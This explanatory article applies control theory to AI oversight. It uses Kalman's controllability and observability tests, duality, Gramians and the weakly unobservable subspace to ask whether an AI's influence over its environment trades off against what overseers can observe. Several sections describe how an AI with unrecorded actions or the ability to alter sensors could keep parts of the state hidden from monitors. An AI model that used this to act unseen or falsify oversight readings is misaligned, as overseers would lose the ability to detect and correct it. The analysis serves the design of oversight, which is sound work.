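# The trade-off between an AI system's controllability and its observability by overseers

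## What do controllability and observability mean when an AI acts and people watch?

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics about steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft, chemical reactors and power grids. Two of its central concepts are controllability, the ability to drive a system into any condition by choosing its inputs, and observability, the ability to work out its internal condition from measurements. The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both concepts mathematically and gave a test for each in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960).

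AI safety researchers have adopted the terms "controllability" and "observability" because they fit a concern about capable AI systems. An AI that can change more of its surroundings can do more good and more harm, and the people responsible for it need to know the state of those surroundings. If giving the AI more influence always made its surroundings harder for people to observe, every gain in usefulness would reduce safety.

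A version of this worry arose in aviation before it arose in AI. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recalls test pilots who were uncomfortable in aircraft whose autopilot had separated the joystick from the control surfaces. The autopilot flew precisely, but the pilots could no longer feel through the stick how the aircraft was behaving. The author proposed leaving the autopilot in charge of the surfaces and driving the joystick from a running estimate of the aircraft's state, with a switch that returned control to the pilot. This is one engineer's recollection, not a documented trial. Still, the remedy restored the missing signal without taking authority away from the autopilot, so in this instance at least, good control did not require the loss of information.

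### The environment, the AI and the overseers

Kalman called the physical object under control the plant. Its inputs are the quantities someone can change, such as the position of a car's steering wheel, and its outputs are those someone can measure directly, such as the speed on the speedometer. Its state is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict what the plant will do later, given its future inputs. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, treated the state as an abstract quantity that nobody measures directly, whereas inputs and outputs have a concrete physical meaning.

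When an AI acts and people watch, the plant is the AI's environment, which might be a company's accounts, a codebase or a warehouse. The AI sets the inputs through its actuators, the points at which it acts on the environment. The overseers, who are people or the tools they rely on, read the outputs through sensors and try to infer the state. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes their work as a loop in which they monitor the task, assess the risks, decide, and intervene if necessary, for example when a radiologist overrides a diagnostic system. Observability concerns the monitoring step. Even full power to intervene is of little use to an overseer if the sensor readings do not distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

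"An AI's controllability" can mean either its influence, which is how much of the environment it can drive through its inputs, or its steerability, which is how far people can direct the AI itself. An AI can have much of one and little of the other. A chess program that obeys every instruction is highly steerable but has almost no influence, while a trading system that nobody can correct in time may have a great deal of influence and little steerability. The question of a trade-off with observability concerns influence, so unqualified "controllability" here means the AI's ability to drive its environment.

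Writers on AI risk often use "control" to mean steerability. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that "loss of control" mostly refers to losing control of the AI. They distinguish this from people losing the ability to influence the world as they want, and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, they argue, people must be able to sense, decide and intervene, and an AI can disrupt any of these abilities without gaining control of anything itself.

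### A linear model and an account

The standard model is linear and moves in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

A bank account illustrates what each symbol does. The account has a balance and a standing monthly payment, which adds to the balance when positive and reduces it when negative. The AI can change the standing payment but cannot change the balance directly. The overseers see only the balance.

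| Symbol | Meaning | In the account |
|---|---|---|
| x(k) | the state at step k | balance and standing payment in month k |
| u(k) | the AI's input | change in the standing payment |
| y(k) | the overseers' reading | the balance |
| A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | how the state evolves without input | the payment joins the balance and stays in force |
| B = [0, 1]ᵀ | the AI's actuators | acts on the payment only |
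| C = [1, 0] | the overseers' sensors | reads the balance only |

Each inner bracket of A is a row, and the raised T turns a row into a column. In words, next month's balance is this month's balance plus this month's payment, and next month's payment is this month's payment plus any change the AI makes.

### The test for controllability

Applying the first equation twice gives x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1). After n steps, where n is the number of state variables, the pattern is

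x(n) − Aⁿx(0) = Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0).

The left side is the gap between the AI's target state and the state the system would reach on its own. The right side is a combination of the columns of B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, with weights that the AI chooses. The AI can close every possible gap exactly when n of those columns are linearly independent, meaning that the controllability matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* (Antsaklis and Michel, 2007) explains why more steps do not help an AI that fails this test. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every higher power of A is a linear combination of the lower ones, so further steps add no new directions.

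In the account, B is [0, 1]ᵀ and AB is [1, 1]ᵀ. These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the AI can bring the account to any combination of balance and payment within two months. Suppose the balance starts at 1,000 with a standing payment of 100, and the AI aims for a balance of 500 with no standing payment. In the first month, the AI changes the payment by −700, to −600, while the old payment of 100 raises the balance to 1,100. In the second month, it changes the payment by +600, to zero, while the payment of −600 lowers the balance to 500.

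The system would not be controllable if the AI could make single deposits and withdrawals but not alter the standing payment. B would then be [1, 0]ᵀ and AB would be the same column. The matrix [B AB] would have rank 1, so the AI could never influence the payment.

Control theorists use "controllable" in two slightly different senses. Kalman's 1960 definition requires only that every state can be brought to zero by some input. The test above requires that the input can move the system from any state to any other, which textbooks often call reachability. In an extreme example from Antsaklis and Michel, x(k+1) = 0, every state goes to zero in one step although the input has no effect. The two definitions are equivalent when A is invertible, as it is for the account.

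Passing the test does not guarantee that the AI can stay in a state it reaches. The account's balance stays constant only when the standing payment is zero, so the AI can reach any combination of balance and payment but can hold only those with no payment. The test also does not account for limits on the inputs. A bank that refused to let the payment fall below −200 would block the two-month plan above, although both matrices, and therefore the rank, would be unchanged.

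### The test for observability

The overseers have the reverse problem. They know the readings and want to find the state. Each reading y(k) is the sum of CAᵏx(0), which comes from the starting state, and the accumulated effect of the AI's inputs. If the overseers know the inputs and the matrices, they can calculate the second part and subtract it. This leaves a set of linear equations in which the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ multiply the unknown x(0). The equations have a single solution exactly when this stack of rows, the observability matrix, has rank n. If the rank is lower, some non-zero change to the starting state leaves every reading the same, however long the overseers watch. Once they have found x(0), they can compute all later states from the first equation of the model.

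For the account, C is [1, 0] and CA is [1, 1], so the rank is 2. Balances of 1,000 and then 1,100 imply a standing payment of 100 in the first month. The overseers never measure the payment, but they can infer it from the change in the balance, which they do measure.

The account therefore passes both tests, so the AI can drive the whole state through one actuator and the overseers can recover it through one sensor.

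The second test does not measure accuracy. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* notes that measurement noise, model errors, numerical conditioning and bandwidth all limit how well a physical observer performs, even where the ideal linear theory allows estimation errors to shrink as fast as the designer chooses. If each balance in the example could be wrong by 50 in either direction, the payment the overseers infer from two balances could be wrong by 100.

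Moving the sensor can also make the system unobservable to the overseers without changing the AI's control over it. If the overseers read the standing payment instead of the balance, C is [0, 1], CA is also [0, 1], and the rank drops to 1. They can add up the payments to follow every change in the balance, but the readings are the same whether the account began with 1,000 or 1,000,000. The AI can still drive the balance to any value.

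The input can thus affect a state variable that the output doesn't reveal. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, a chapter of the same title in a different textbook, works through Kalman's result that any linear system splits into four parts, according to whether the input affects them and whether the output reveals them. Overseers of an AI have most reason to fear the part that the input affects but the output doesn't reveal. This part is also easy to overlook. Kalman proved that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable, so overseers who model the environment purely from a log of actions and readings will miss the rest. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed this kind of omission for many inaccurate stability analyses in the engineering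 of his day.

### The vocabulary in AI safety

Most writers who have applied these ideas to AI safety treat the AI as the plant and people as the source of its inputs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and collects impossibility results from several fields in support. Under control theory he lists uncontrollability and unobservability, which he describes as "dual aspects of the same problem". His argument relies on these definitions more than they justify. Kalman's tests establish that some systems cannot be controlled, but others, including the bank account, pass both tests. Showing that an advanced AI is one of the uncontrollable systems would require a model of it.

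Yampolskiy quotes a passage on regulation from the cybernetics literature that describes something closer to a real conflict between controlling and observing. A regulator gets information about disturbances only through the error it is trying to remove. The better it performs, the smaller the error becomes and the less information the error carries, so a perfect regulator of this type would eliminate the signal it needs. The conflict arises because the regulator uses the same signal to measure its success and to detect disturbances. Overseers who have their own sensor don't necessarily face this conflict.

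In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) holds that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, relies too much on observations of particular models and lacks the formal guarantees that control engineers expect. He proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computer hardware up to social governance, each with its own state variables, measurable signals and means of control. In his toy model, the state is the vector of the AI's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the input is the training update, and the output is a single score for performance or safety. He acknowledges the objection that real models have billions of parameters and behave in strongly nonlinear ways. He answers that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds.

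By Kalman's tests, this toy model is fully controllable, but it isn't fully observable if it has more than one weight. It is controllable because the update acts on every weight separately. Without updates the weights don't change, so A is the identity matrix and every row of the observability matrix is a copy of the same readout. The matrix therefore has rank 1 however many weights there are, and the developers can recover only one weighted sum of the weights from the score alone.

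*Controllable AI* (2026) describes much the same problem for the overseer of an autonomous agent. The overseer can act on the agent only through an intervention and sees only a readout, never the agent's internal state.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use control theory to distinguish control from oversight, which regulations often conflate. They define control as operational measures, taken before or during a system's operation, that prevent failures. Oversight detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives against them, either afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. They say all oversight requires the ability to detect failures, so an auditor who reads logs for past errors but cannot identify what happened provides no oversight. Technical control also requires sufficient observability and a fully specified environment, among other conditions.

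They also write, citing Kalman, that controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. Kalman's definition includes neither requirement, though both are sound advice for anyone designing a controller. The matrix C does not appear in the test for controllability, so a party can have full influence over an environment it cannot see. It needs feedback when it has to choose the right input without knowing the state. Overseers therefore cannot assume that an AI's influence is limited to what it, or they, can measure.

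### Recorded inputs, hidden inputs and altered sensors

The observability test assumed that the overseers know what the AI did, which is true when every action passes through a channel they record. In the account example, the balances of 1,000 and 1,100 show that the starting payment was 100. A log of the AI's two changes then gives the payment in every later month (−600, then zero). With such a log, whether the overseers can recover the state depends only on A and C.

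Hidden inputs are actions that the overseers neither record nor measure directly. Without the log, overseers who have just read 1,100 know that the payment was 100 a month ago, but not that it is now −600. Whether they can later work out this value from the readings alone depends on where the AI acts as well as on what they measure, so B matters when inputs are hidden.

The AI's inputs may also affect the sensors themselves, for example if the AI can edit the bank statement. The reading may then differ from Cx(k), and a rank computed from C no longer describes the sensors that overseers have. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyzes a hypothetical intelligence agency that has an AI read conversations and flag planned bomb threats. These flags are the agency's main sensor, and one failure scenario is deception through them. In the design,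 human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged conversations and compare the flags with information from other sources. Those checks help only as long as the AI cannot alter them too, and overseers need more independent readings as the number that the AI can falsify grows.

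## Does the duality between steering and inferring imply a trade-off?

The test for observability is the test for controllability with the matrices transposed. Kalman's duality theorem therefore lets us turn any question about inferring a state into a question about steering one. Yampolskiy was referring to this link when he called uncontrollability and unobservability dual aspects of the same problem. The theorem doesn't imply that overseers lose information whenever an AI gains influence, because the steering and the inferring that it connects happen in two different systems.

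### The theorem and its proof

The dual of a system with matrices A, B and C has a state z that evolves as

z(k+1) = Aᵀz(k) + Cᵀv(k)

with readings Bᵀz(k). The old sensors, transposed, have become actuators, and the old actuators have become sensors. The theorem is that the pair (A, C) is observable exactly when the pair (Aᵀ, Cᵀ) is controllable.

The observability matrix of the original system stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹. The transpose of CAᵏ is (Aᵀ)ᵏCᵀ, so transposing the whole stack gives [Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ, …, (Aᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹Cᵀ], the controllability matrix of the dual. A matrix and its transpose have the same rank, so if either has rank n, both do, and the original system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable. The same argument with B in place of C proves that the original system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable.

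Kalman described three operations that convert a system into its dual: transposing the matrix that governs the system's evolution, swapping the constraints on inputs and outputs, and reversing time. Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, remark that control courses rarely stress the time reversal.

The bank account shows what the reversal of time means. Its overseers find the starting payment by subtracting the first balance from the second, so they give the first reading a weight of −1 and the second a weight of +1. In the dual of the account, the actuator acts on the first variable, which feeds the second. Bringing this dual system from rest to the state [0, 1]ᵀ in two steps takes inputs of +1 and then −1, because the state after two steps is [1, 1]ᵀv(0) + [1, 0]ᵀv(1). These inputs are the overseers' two weights in the opposite order. Kalman proved in general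 that the fastest way to observe a system is also the fastest way to control its dual.

Kim and Mehta also derive a geometric form of the theorem for continuous time. The starting states that produce no output are exactly those perpendicular to every state the dual can reach. No input can therefore push the dual in a direction that the overseers cannot see.

The theorem relates what overseers can infer in the original system to what someone could steer in the dual by acting where the sensors used to be. It doesn't involve the AI's actuators, B, so it has no consequence for what the AI can steer in the original system.

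### A chain and its reversal

Consider an AI that sets the standing weekly delivery to a warehouse. Each delivery adds to the stock, and each item in stock adds a dollar a week to a running storage bill. A negative delivery removes goods. The three variables form a chain, delivery → stock → bill, with

A = [[1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1]].

An actuator at the head of the chain can control all three states, because with B = [1, 0, 0]ᵀ the columns of the controllability matrix, [1, 0, 0]ᵀ, [1, 1, 0]ᵀ and [1, 2, 1]ᵀ, are independent. All three states can also be worked out from a single sensor at the tail, which measures the bill. If the delivery stays the same and the bill is 2,000, then 2,500, then 3,020 dollars, the stock was 500 items in the first week and 520 in the second, so the standing delivery was 20.

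Moving the actuator or the sensor to the other end of the chain gives four arrangements:

| AI's actuator | Overseers' sensor | Rank for controllability | Rank for observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivery | bill | 3 | 3 |
| delivery | delivery | 3 | 1 |
| bill | bill | 1 | 3 |
| bill | delivery | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations of full and partial rank occur in the same warehouse. An AI that can only add charges and credits to the bill has little influence. Moving its actuator from the bill to the delivery gives it complete influence without changing the overseers' rank. If there were a trade-off, the overseers' rank in the last column would have to fall as the AI's influence in the column before it rose.

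Transposing A reverses the arrows, so the chain becomes bill → stock → delivery. Full control now requires an actuator at the bill, and full observation requires a sensor at the delivery, so the actuator and sensor have swapped places. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) likewise describes duality in network terms as flipping the direction of every link, and Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, wrote of "reversing arrows". No real warehouse works like this, since a storage bill doesn't generate stock. The dual is a tool for calculation that, for example, lets designers reuse an algorithm for placing actuators to place sensors. A controllable dual doesn't give anyone more control over the actual warehouse.

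### How easily the AI can push, and how clearly it shows

A rank is all or nothing. Gramians measure degrees. Over N steps, the controllability and observability Gramians are

W_c = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᴺ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹

W_o = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹CᵀCAᴺ⁻¹.

Both Gramians relate to energy, which here means a sum of squares. If the system starts in state x and receives no input, its readings are Cx, CAx and so on, and their squares add up to xᵀW_ox. The larger this sum is, the more clearly the state shows in the readings, and noise may hide a state whose sum is small. The other Gramian is W_c = MMᵀ, where M is the matrix [B, AB, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]. The lowest-energy inputs that bring the system from rest to x are MᵀW_c⁻¹x, and their energy is xᵀW_c⁻¹x.

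In the warehouse, with the actuator at the delivery, the sensor at the bill and a horizon of three weeks, changing only the delivery by one unit takes the AI an energy of 1. The same change takes 2 for the stock and 6 for the bill. In the readings, these changes produce energies of 1, 5 and 3 respectively. The change that takes the AI the least energy therefore also produces the least energy in the readings, even though both ranks are full. This isn't a law either, and *On the Input-Output Behavior of a Geothermal Energy Storage* (2022) describes the opposite possibility, a state that is difficult to reach but easy to observe.

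The two Gramians must be equal when A is symmetric and the overseers have a sensor wherever the AI has an actuator, so that C = Bᵀ. Substituting Bᵀ for C and A for Aᵀ then turns W_o into W_c term by term. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) shows that the observability Gramian of any system is the controllability Gramian of its dual, and a system of this kind is its own dual.

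In a system of two adjoining rooms, the temperature of the second room can be hard both for an AI to control and for its overseers to observe. Each hour, each room keeps half of its warmth, passes a quarter to the other room and loses the rest outdoors, so A = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]]. The AI can heat or cool the first room, and the overseers have a thermometer there. To leave the second room one degree warmer after two hours and the first room unchanged, the AI has to heat by 4 and then cool by 2, which takes an energy of 4² + 2² = 20. A degree of warmth that starts in the second room produces readings of 0 and then 0.25, an energy of 0² + 0.25² = 0.0625.

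Adding a heater and a thermometer to the second room as well lowers the AI's cost from 20 to about 0.79 and raises the energy in the overseers' readings from 0.0625 to 1.3125. Influence and visibility both increase, which is the opposite of a trade-off. But the increase in visibility comes from the new thermometer. Adding only the heater would lower the AI's cost by the same amount and leave the readings as faint as before.

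Symmetry is also a restrictive condition. Heat flows both ways between rooms, but many environments where an AI might act have one-way effects, as the warehouse does.

### Hankel singular values

Gramians depend on the units of the state. If the storage bill is expressed in cents, changing it by one unit takes 10,000 times less energy, although the warehouse is the same. The Hankel singular values don't depend on the units. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_cW_o, usually with both Gramians taken over an unlimited horizon, which requires a stable system. A change of coordinates x = Tx′ turns W_cW_o into T⁻¹W_cW_oT, which has the same eigenvalues.

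In any stable system that is both controllable and observable, engineers can choose coordinates in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal, with the Hankel singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on the diagonal. Moving the state one unit along the i-th direction then takes an input energy of 1/σᵢ and produces an output energy of σᵢ in later readings, so the ratio of output to input energy is σᵢ². *Kernel Methods for the Approximation of Nonlinear Systems* (2011) characterizes the same numbers as the singular values of the map from past inputs to future outputs. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) describes directions with large values as strongly influenced by the input and strongly affecting the output. For the two rooms with one heater and one thermometer, the values are about 1.52 for a direction that is mostly the first room's temperature and 0.15 for one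 that is mostly the second's.

The Gramians are equal because the engineer chose coordinates that make them equal. *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction* points out that controllability and observability may not be correlated in the original coordinates, so the equal Gramians don't prove that whatever is easy to influence is also easy to observe.

A Hankel singular value combines controllability and observability, so it also merges two situations that overseers need to tell apart. It is zero both for a part of the environment that the AI can affect but the overseers cannot see and for a part that the overseers can see but the AI cannot affect. Engineers who simplify a model usually discard the directions with the smallest values because these contribute least to the relation between input and output. This is risky for overseers, since the discarded directions may include ones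 in which the AI could act unseen. They would do better to examine the controllability and observability Gramians separately, in units that reflect what they care about.

### When each party needs only part of the state

Overseers rarely need to know the whole state x, and an AI rarely needs to control all of it. Let z = Fx be the target, where F is a matrix with independent rows that picks out the relevant quantities. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2025) worked out how much of Kalman's duality still holds for targets in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*.

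Steering and inferring a target place different demands on the system. Steering the target z only requires being able to bring it to any chosen value, even if that disturbs the rest of the state. This is called output controllability, and it holds when F times the controllability matrix has the same rank as F. Inferring z requires that no unobservable part of the state contributes to it. This property, functional observability, holds when every row of F is a linear combination of the rows of the observability matrix O.

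Montanari and colleagues prove that one implication always holds, which they call weak duality: if overseers can infer a target in the original system, the same target can be steered in the dual. Their proof uses Gramians, but a short argument from the ranks also works. The dual's controllability matrix is Oᵀ. If the dual's inputs could not steer the target fully, some non-zero vector v would satisfy vᵀFOᵀ = 0, so O(Fᵀv) = 0 and the overseers could not detect Fᵀv. But because they can infer the target, Fᵀv is a combination of the rows of O, and the only such combination that O sends to zero is the zero vector. Fᵀv would therefore be zero, and since the rows of F are independent, v would be zero too, which is a contradiction.

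The converse, strong duality, needs a further condition. Let W be the Gramian that the original system and its dual share. The image of W contains the directions that the overseers can see, and its kernel contains those they can't. These two sets are perpendicular, and strong duality holds exactly when they remain perpendicular after F maps them to target values. When the target is the full state, F is the identity, so the condition always holds and strong duality reduces to Kalman's theorem. When the target is a single number, F maps both sets into the same line, so they can be perpendicular only if F sends one of them entirely to zero.

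The duality gap is the number of target dimensions that inputs can steer in the dual system minus the number that overseers can infer in the original system. It is never negative.

Their example has five variables:

- Variable 5 is the only one with a sensor. Variables 2, 3 and 4 all affect it with the same strength.
- Variable 5 affects variable 1, which affects variable 2, the target.
- Variables 3 and 4 never change.
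- Variable 2 has a self-loop, a coefficient a₂₂ by which its own value adds to its rate of change.

When a₂₂ is not zero, variable 2's contribution to the readings has its own pattern over time, so the overseers can separate it from the constant contribution of variables 3 and 4 and infer the target. They can never separate variables 3 and 4 from each other. When a₂₂ is zero, variable 2's contribution has no such pattern. Adding one to variable 2 and subtracting one from variable 3 then leaves every reading unchanged, so the overseers cannot infer the target.

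In the dual, the actuator is at variable 5 and the arrows are reversed. The actuator's input can bring variable 2 to any value, whether or not a₂₂ is zero. When a₂₂ is zero, variables 3 and 4 move in step with variable 2, which doesn't matter if only the target needs to be controlled. The dual therefore remains output controllable even though the original has lost functional observability, and the gap is 1.

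This gap is between two systems, but when a system is its own dual, as the two rooms were, the gap exists within a single environment and weakens the reassuring result from the Gramians. In one example, a central room contains a heater and a thermometer and has an identical side room on either side, and the target is the temperature of the left-hand room. Starting from known temperatures, the AI can bring that room to any temperature, warming the right-hand room equally. The side rooms affect the overseers' thermometer only through the sum of their temperatures, so the overseers cannot tell from its readings how warm the left-hand room was at the start. The AI can therefore steer a target that the overseers cannot infer, even in the arrangement most favorable to them. Time helps the overseers in this case, because any initial difference between the side rooms fades as they lose heat.

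Montanari and colleagues also found a difference of degree in simulated chains of increasing length. Each chain has a symmetric A, with a single actuator in place of the AI and a single sensor, both at the first node. The target is the sum of all the nodes. As the chain grew, the energy needed to steer the sum stayed constant, but the energy that the sum contributed to the sensor's readings fell. The steering energy stayed constant because the links only move quantities between nodes, so the sum responds directly to the input however long the chain is. Inferring the sum requires information from distant nodes, which reaches the sensor more faintly as the chain grows. An AI might similarly be able to shift an organization's total spending through one account, while that account reveals less about the total as the organization grows.

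The gap closes under a stricter standard for steering. Montanari and colleagues prove that a fixed feedback rule can reshape every mode of behavior that affects the target if and only if the target is functionally observable in the dual system. In the three-room example, the AI can bring the left-hand room to a chosen temperature at a chosen moment, but it fails the stricter standard because no feedback rule for its heater can change how fast the temperature difference between the side rooms fades.

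### Recorded inputs do not affect the estimation error

In a linear system with recorded inputs, nothing the AI does makes the overseers' estimates less accurate, even if the environment is noisy. A trade-off might still arise in other noisy systems if a more active AI made those estimates less accurate.

Add random disturbances w(k) to the state equation and random sensor noise r(k) to the readings, with covariances Q and R that do not depend on the AI's inputs. The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state in this setting, updates the overseers' estimate x̂ as follows, in the form that *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) uses:

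x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L(k)[y(k) − Cx̂(k)].

The first two terms predict the next state from the model and the log of inputs. The last term corrects the prediction by the gap between the actual and the expected reading, with a weight L(k) called the gain. Subtracting this equation from the true state equation gives the error e = x − x̂:

e(k+1) = [A − L(k)C]e(k) + w(k) − L(k)r(k).

The term Bu(k) appears in both equations and cancels. The gain doesn't bring it back. If P(k) is the covariance of the error, then

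L(k) = AP(k)Cᵀ[CP(k)Cᵀ + R]⁻¹

P(k+1) = AP(k)Aᵀ + Q − L(k)CP(k)Aᵀ.

Neither B nor u appears, so the overseers can calculate the accuracy of their estimates before the AI acts. Giving the AI more actuators, or letting it use them more forcefully, does not change that accuracy as long as the log is complete.

Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example with a single state variable and every coefficient equal to 1. The variable's variance starts at 1, a disturbance raises it to 2, and a reading with a noise variance of 1 then reduces it to 2/3. These values are the same whether the input is 0 or 2. Control theorists say such a system has no dual effect, a term Corva traces to Bar-Shalom and Tse. "Dual" here refers to the two effects an input may have, steering the state and changing how well someone can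 know it, and is unrelated to transposed matrices.

Duality in Kalman's sense also leads to this conclusion. Kim and Mehta show that choosing the best weights for the readings is equivalent to choosing the best inputs for the dual system. Those inputs minimize a sum of three terms, one each for the initial uncertainty, the disturbances and the sensor noise, and the minimum equals the smallest possible estimation error. This problem does not involve the AI's actuators or inputs either.

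Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) warn in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that many early authors took the independence for granted once they had seen the control term cancel. An AI that reacts to the readings by a nonlinear rule could, in principle, change how much information later readings carry. This doesn't happen in discrete time, because each input depends only on earlier readings, so overseers can subtract its effect step by step and recover the readings they would have had if the AI had done nothing. In continuous time, the feedback rule must meet further conditions for this to work.

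An AI with private sensors wouldn't gain an advantage by acting on their readings. The error equation above holds for any sequence of inputs, however the AI chose them, so the filter performs as well as before. The log might even help the overseers, since the AI's choices could reveal something about what it had seen.

The cancellation depends on the system being linear and the log being accurate. When an input also changes how the sensors read the state, the filter's covariance depends on that input, as Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) show in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*. If the AI's true input differs from the logged one by d(k), the error equation gains a term Bd(k).

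## What can overseers infer when the AI's actions are not recorded?

Without a log, the unlogged part d(k) is the AI's entire input, and the overseers have only the readings. In the bank account example, they can still work out what the AI did, but only after a delay. When the AI took the account from 1,000 to 500, the balances were 1,000, 1,100, 500 and 500. The differences between successive balances, 100, −600 and 0, are the standing payments. The differences between successive payments, −700 and +600, are the AI's two changes. The overseers therefore learn each payment one month late and each action two months late, using a single sensor.

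This works only because the AI has a single way to change the balance. For the general case, control theorists use a stricter notion of observability and a subspace that measures how far a system falls short of it.

### States that the AI can keep out of sight

A system is strongly observable if the readings determine the state even when the inputs are unknown. *Strong detectability and observers* (Hautus, 1983) defines this for linear systems as the condition that if every reading is zero, the state must be zero throughout, whatever the inputs. Checking this one case is enough because the difference between any two histories of a linear system also obeys the model. If two different histories of the environment gave the same readings, their difference would be a nonzero history whose readings were all zero, which the definition rules out.

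In a system that fails the test, the AI can start from some non-zero state and choose inputs that keep every reading at zero. Trentelman, Stoorvogel and Hautus (2001), in their textbook *Control Theory for Linear Systems*, call the set of all such states the weakly unobservable subspace. Its usual symbol is V*. It is the largest subspace V that meets two conditions:

V ⊆ ker C and AV ⊆ V + im B.

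ker C is the set of states that give a reading of zero, and im B is the set of changes that the AI's hidden actuators can make to the state in one step. The second condition means that from any state in V, the actuators can keep the next state in V, even if the environment alone would move it out. A largest such subspace exists because the sum of any two subspaces that meet the conditions also meets them.

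Marro, Morbidi and colleagues, in *Geometric Control Theory for Linear Systems*, give the procedure for computing it. Start with V₁ = ker C and repeat

Vᵢ = ker C ∩ A⁻¹(Vᵢ₋₁ + im B),

where A⁻¹(…) denotes all the states that A sends into the set in brackets, whether or not A has an inverse. V₁ contains the states that show nothing now, V₂ those that the AI can also keep from showing at the next step, and so on. The sequence stops shrinking after at most n steps, and what remains is V*.

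Basile and Marro (1969), in *On the Observability of Linear, Time-Invariant Systems with Unknown Inputs*, proved that V* is exactly what the overseers lose. From the readings alone they can determine the state up to an unknown vector in V*, and no method can do better. Their proof works in continuous time and differentiates the readings. In discrete time, later readings take the place of derivatives. The overseers begin with y(k) = Cx(k). The next reading is

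y(k+1) = CAx(k) + CBu(k),

which involves the hidden input. They keep only those combinations of sensors in which the term CBu(k) cancels, and each of these gives them a new equation for x(k) that is free of the AI's actions. They then repeat the step with the longer list of equations until it yields nothing new. Any state that satisfies all these equations with readings of zero lies in V*. The other half of the proof is short: from a state in V* the AI can hold every reading at zero, so the readings cannot reveal that the state was there.

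CB is zero for the account because a change in the standing payment doesn't affect the next balance. The overseers can therefore use the entire next reading, which gives them the same two independent rows as when the inputs were recorded. So V* contains only the zero state, and the account is strongly observable.

### When the AI can also make one-off transfers

If the AI can also make one-off deposits and withdrawals without recording them, B gains the column [1, 0]ᵀ. The next balance then depends on the unrecorded transfer, and with only one sensor, the overseers can't combine readings to cancel it out. The only row they obtain is [1, 0]. V* consists of every state with a balance of zero, so the standing payment could have any value. A rise from 1,000 to 1,100 might come from a payment of 100, a single deposit of 100, or a payment of 5,000 and a withdrawal of 4,900.

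This can happen even if the AI is not hiding anything. If it never makes a transfer, the balances are the same as before, but the overseers can no longer conclude from them that the payment is 100, because the AI could have made a transfer without a record.

Two remedies restore observability. If the bank records the transfers, the overseers can subtract them, which leaves the original account with V* equal to zero. Basile and Marro show that any mixture of recorded and hidden inputs reduces in this way to a problem with only the hidden ones. The overseers can also add a sensor on the standing payment. C is then the identity matrix, so they read the whole state directly and can work out each transfer from the change in the balance that the payment does not account for.

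Recording the wrong action doesn't help. If the overseers log changes to the standing payment but not the transfers, they can work out how far the payment has moved from its starting value but not what that value was, so V* is as large as it was without the log.

### More hidden influence never helps the overseers

The account is an example of a general rule that adding a hidden actuator enlarges V* or leaves it unchanged, while adding a sensor shrinks V* or leaves it unchanged.

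Both halves follow from the definition. When the AI gains an actuator, im B grows or stays the same. The old V* still lies in ker C, and AV* still lies in V* + im B, so the old V* meets the conditions for the new system. The new V* is the largest subspace that meets them, so it contains the old one. When the overseers gain a sensor, ker C shrinks or stays the same. The new V* therefore also lies in the old ker C and meets the conditions for the old system, so the old V* contains it.

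This is the nearest thing in linear theory to a real trade-off between influence and observability. It is also weaker than it may sound, since "leaves it unchanged" is a common outcome. In the warehouse, where deliveries add to the stock and the stock adds to the storage bill, the overseers' one sensor reads the bill. The AI's hidden actuators can be in several places:

| AI's hidden actuators | Rank for controllability | Dimension of V* | What the overseers cannot infer |
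|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| delivery | 3 | 0 | nothing |
| stock | 2 | 1 | delivery |
| bill | 1 | 2 | delivery and stock |
| delivery and bill | 3 | 2 | delivery and stock |

If an AI with no actuator is given one at the delivery, it gains complete control of the warehouse, and V* stays at zero. The only disadvantage for the overseers is that they learn the stock one week late, the delivery two weeks late and the AI's change to the delivery three weeks late. If an AI already has an actuator at the bill, adding one at the delivery also takes it from little control to full control without enlarging V*.

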